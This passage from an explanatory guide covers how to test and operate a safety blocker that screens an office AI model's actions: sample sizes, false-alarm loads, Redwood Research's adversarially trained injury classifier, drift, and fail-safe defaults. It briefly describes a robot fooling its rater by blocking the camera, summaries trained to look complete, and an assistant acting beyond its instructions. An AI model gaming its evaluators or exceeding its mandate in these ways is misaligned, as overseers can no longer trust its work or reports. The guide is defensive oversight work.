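To claim that the blocker misses fewer than one harmful action in 1,000, the firm therefore needs about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. If the blocker misses one case, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the firm needs about 4,700 cases to make the same claim. The firm should fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good gives a bad blocker several chances to pass. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses limits that stay valid however often someone looks at the results, but they require somewhat more cases.

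All 3,000 test cases have to be harmful actions. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 is harmful. If the firm watched 3,000 ordinary actions instead, an assistant with no blocker would have a 74% chance of doing no harm and passing the test. Finding 3,000 harmful actions in ordinary use would take about 30 million actions, so the firm will have to invent most of its test cases.

Testing alone is impractical for showing much lower failure rates. By the same rule, showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proposes proving mathematically that most inputs can't cause a failure, then testing only the rest. If the proof covers 99% of cases, the tests need to show a rate of one in 10 million for the remaining 1%, which takes about 30 million clean runs. The firm can't prove much about a language model, but it can withdraw the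 assistant's permission to delete anything permanently. It then no longer needs to test the assistant's judgement about permanent deletion.

### What the rule assumes

The rule of three treats every case as independent of the others. If a language model wrote the 3,000 cases from 100 templates, the blocker will tend to get all the cases from one template right or all of them wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a study of published safety tests, uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by

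1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per template and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. With 30 cases per template and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 cases are worth only about 770, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation for the final figure.

The steps of an agent's run aren't independent either, because each depends on what came before, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out. If the firm tests the whole assistant, it should count runs instead of steps. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this for a simulated robot and calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to claim, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 5% of runs fail.

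Running one task many times does not replace testing on many different tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares AI developers' published results and finds that an OpenAI figure comes from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can go directly into a formula that assumes independent trials. A failure rate reported as 0% without a count may also be a small rate rounded down.

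The test cases must also occur in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose the firm tests 2,000 harmful deletions, of which the blocker misses 2, and 1,000 harmful emails, of which it misses 10. The overall miss rate is 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%. But if 80% of the harmful actions in real use are emails, the rate to expect is

0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 1% = 0.82%

which is twice as high. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends re-weighting of this kind when a set of tests already exists. It requires an estimate of how often each kind of case occurs, and it can't help with a kind of harm that the tests leave out.

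Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of similarity, requests in the collections scored about 0.18 when compared with each other and about 0.06 when compared with the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the collections could still resemble the requests of people who mean harm. Without evidence linking the test to real use, a test that finds no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in use.

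Finally, the test labels have to be right, because a test can't reveal a mistake that its labels share with the blocker's training labels. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting its finding of no harm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that its formulas for agents depend on assumptions the tests don't check.

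### Thousands of alarms for a few harmful actions

Suppose the assistant takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The blocker catches 95% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker raises an alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Blocker lets the action through | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

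Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. The blocker makes few mistakes on either kind of action, but there are so many harmless actions that 1% of them far outnumber the harmful ones.

Reviewing every alarm at 30 seconds each would take people about 84 hours, and they would find one harmful action in every 106 alarms. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time, and the firm would not notice this from the daily work. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the firm's reviewers did no better, they would stop 13 of the 95 harmful actions, and the blocker and reviewers together would prevent 13% of the harm instead of 95%. To check, the firm can mix known harmful examples into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop.

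It can also reduce the number of false alarms. One way is to raise the blocker's threshold. For half of the alarms to be real, though, the blocker could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless action in 10,500, and a threshold that high would probably make it miss many more harmful actions. A second check on the alarms is often better. If the check keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, reviewers get about 590 alarms, of which 90 are real. The share of real alarms rises to 15%, while missed harmful actions rise from 5 to about 10.

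This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the blocker's mistakes. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* warns that safeguards built on the same language model may fail together. Using different models helps only partly, because they were trained on much of the same text.

### Two misses in 2,447

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reduce the error rate of a classifier trained on human labels to a very low level. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and the classifier had to reject any sentence that described a new injury. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. The researchers chose this task because people without special training could recognise a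 failure.

More than 100 people labelled examples, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. For the test, two people labelled each of 100,033 story excerpts, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled 2,447 excerpts as containing injuries. The final classifier missed 2 of these, or 0.08%, and wrongly rejected about 25% of the harmless excerpts.

With two misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 6.3/n, so the true rate could be as high as 0.26%. Even a test of this size doesn't establish a rate below 0.1%. The first two labellers also disagreed on 391 excerpts, and the result could have changed considerably if the third person had decided a few of them differently.

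About nine in ten of the excerpts the classifier rejected were harmless. These false alarms did little harm, because the language model could write another sentence and the quality of the accepted sentences hardly suffered. An office assistant often has no equally good alternative to an action that the blocker stops, so the firm probably couldn't tolerate as many false alarms.

Ziegler and colleagues also paid testers to look for injuries that the classifier would accept. They added the examples the testers found to the training set, retrained the classifier and measured how long it took to find another failure. Some testers had a software tool to help them.

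| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Testers without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Testers with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after the extra training, but the classifier made no fewer mistakes on ordinary excerpts. The original had also missed 2 of the 2,447. Testing on ordinary cases and searching for failures therefore measure different things, and a system can improve on one without improving on the other.

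Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* concluded that the project had fallen "well short" of its goal and that the first announcement had been too positive. After that announcement, a researcher found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the testers' style rather than injuries in general. The team also thought it should have retrained the classifier more often, on small batches of new examples, instead of only once while the testers were using their final tools.

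### What a clean test proves in 2026

Kaur's study applies the same kind of arithmetic, without repeating the experiment, to eight collections of test questions for current language models. The largest has 2,100 questions. A model that gave a harmful answer to 0.1% of such questions would have a 12% chance of passing them all. On AdvBench, a well-known collection of 520 harmful requests, the chance would be 59%. The sizes of the collections are measured, but the harm rates are assumed, and some of the collections test other things, such as needless refusals.

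For more common kinds of harm, most of the collections are large enough. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 questions, and seven of the eight have that many. Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result should change someone's mind. If a developer is deciding whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 questions is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is good evidence. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

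A skilled search can provide much more evidence per case. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of testers would find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. The team would therefore be nine times as likely to find nothing if the system were acceptable. A fixed set of questions would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole search counts as one trial because each attempt builds on the last.

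The firm needs to know both percentages to make the comparison. If the testers find a failure in nearly every system, acceptable or not, the firm learns little when they find one in the system they are testing. The firm could estimate the first percentage by deliberately training a copy of the blocker on wrong labels for one kind of harm and giving that copy to the testers. If they miss the fault, then their finding nothing wrong with the real blocker is weak evidence that it works.

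### Change over time and fresh labels

A test result applies to one version of a system under the conditions of the test. The office assistant's users may start giving it new kinds of work, and fraudsters may change their messages. The supplier may also replace the underlying language model, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* concludes that the developers then have to measure the failure rates again on new runs. An agent that keeps learning can cause such a change itself, as Saunders and colleagues found in Road Runner.

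Checking a random sample of real actions won't reveal a rise in misses soon enough. In the example with 1,000,000 actions, the blocker let 989,906 through, 5 of them harmful. Someone who reviewed 3,000 of these would have about a 1.5% chance of seeing even one harmful action. The firm therefore needs a regular supply of new, invented harmful cases that reflect the assistant's current work:

1. Each month, people write and label 300 new harmful cases. They also label a sample of recent real actions, including some that the blocker rated as clearly acceptable.
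2. The firm tests the current blocker on these cases before using any of them for training.
3. It adds the labelled cases to the training set, corrects any older labels that no longer fit the rule, and retrains the blocker.
4. It tests the new version on cases that it has kept out of training, including older ones, in case the blocker has lost an earlier skill.

If the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, a monthly set of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one miss. At 0.1% the chance is still 26%, so one miss is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the blocker has got worse.

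Keeping some old cases out of training also helps the firm find the cause of a decline. If a new version does worse on the same old cases, the cause is in the system. If an unchanged blocker does as well as before on the old cases but worse on new ones, the work or the mail has probably changed, or the new cases are harder. Once the firm trains on a case, it can't use that case to test later versions, so it will keep needing new labels.

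### Can users supply the missing labels?

Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety research, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, propose that users supply much of this supervision for future AI systems that can do many kinds of work. Developers can't anticipate every situation such a system will meet, and training it may take more human judgements than they could collect themselves. Tallinn and Ngo therefore want a continuing cycle in which users evaluate what a system does and developers use the evaluations to train its successors.

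Users could report that a system misunderstood them, left something out or acted without an instruction. They could also mark down a useful action that went beyond the task, such as the office assistant cancelling a subscription when the user had only asked it to file the receipt. Tallinn and Ngo want users to mark this down even if they are glad about the cancellation, because it teaches the system to stay within its instructions.

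The proposal has clear advantages over a test set that the firm writes. Users evaluate the system on the tasks they actually use it for, and their evaluations can reflect a new kind of behaviour within days. Users are also usually the best judges of what they wanted. Tallinn and Ngo prefer explicit evaluations to guesses based on clicks, and think that evaluations of even a small share of a system's actions could be very informative.

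User ratings work less well as labels when users can't tell whether the work is good. Suppose the assistant summarises 1,000 contracts and leaves an important clause out of 50 summaries. Most users ask for a summary because they don't want to read the contract, so they notice only 5 of the omissions and rate the other 995 summaries as good. The apparent error rate is 0.5% instead of 5%, and 45 faulty summaries enter the training set as examples of good work. Training on these labels would teach the assistant to write summaries that look complete, whether or not they are.

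Tallinn and Ngo expect evaluation to become harder as systems become more capable, and point out that even experts struggle to tell a brilliant chess move from a blunder. They also describe an experiment in which a person rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. They suggest that other AI systems could help people judge such work, for example by arguing for opposite conclusions before a human judge, but call this approach still speculative.

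For contracts, the firm can use a simpler method and have a lawyer compare 200 randomly chosen summaries with the originals. The lawyer would find about 10 with a missing clause, which would put the true error rate between roughly 2% and 9%. That is enough to show that users' ratings are far too favourable. Their ratings would still be useful for other questions, such as whether a summary was too long or whether the user had asked for one at all.

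### When the check stops working

Even a well-tested blocker can fail, so the firm has to decide in advance what the assistant does when that happens. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a temporary error in one component on January 24, 2026 made other parts of the system repeat their requests, which overloaded Gmail's spam checks for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Gmail delivered mail that it had not fully checked, with a banner warning that it had not scanned the message for spam, unverified senders or harmful software. Some messages arrived up to 10 minutes late, but Google reports that none were lost.

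Delivering the mail was a reasonable default. An unchecked message does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the banner gave readers a chance to be careful. Holding all mail for five hours would have delayed far more wanted messages than dangerous ones.

A warning gives much less protection when an assistant acts by itself, because the action may take effect before anyone reads the warning. But stopping everything is expensive too. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the threshold formula favours stopping all unchecked actions only if letting harm through is more than 9,999 times as bad as a needless stop. If one permanent deletion in 50 is harmful, a ratio of 49 is enough to justify stopping deletions. The firm should therefore set a default for each kind of action:

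| Action | What the assistant does while the blocker is down |
|---|---|
| Searches the mailbox | Continues |
| Moves messages to a folder | Continues, and lists the moves for the user to check |
| Sends an ordinary email | Holds it until the blocker works again |
| Permanently deletes messages or sends a password | Stops and tells the user |

A program outside the language model has to enforce these defaults, since the assistant might otherwise treat no response from the blocker as approval. The assistant should also limit how often it resubmits an action. Google had to reduce repeated requests to end the Gmail failure. Hundreds of assistants repeatedly resubmitting held emails could overload the firm's blocker in the same way.

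The firm can test all this by switching off the blocker halfway through tasks in copied mailboxes. Stopping a task partway can itself cause problems. For example, the assistant may have told a supplier that the signed contract is attached to a second email. If the blocker fails before that email goes out, the user needs to know that the supplier is still waiting for it.
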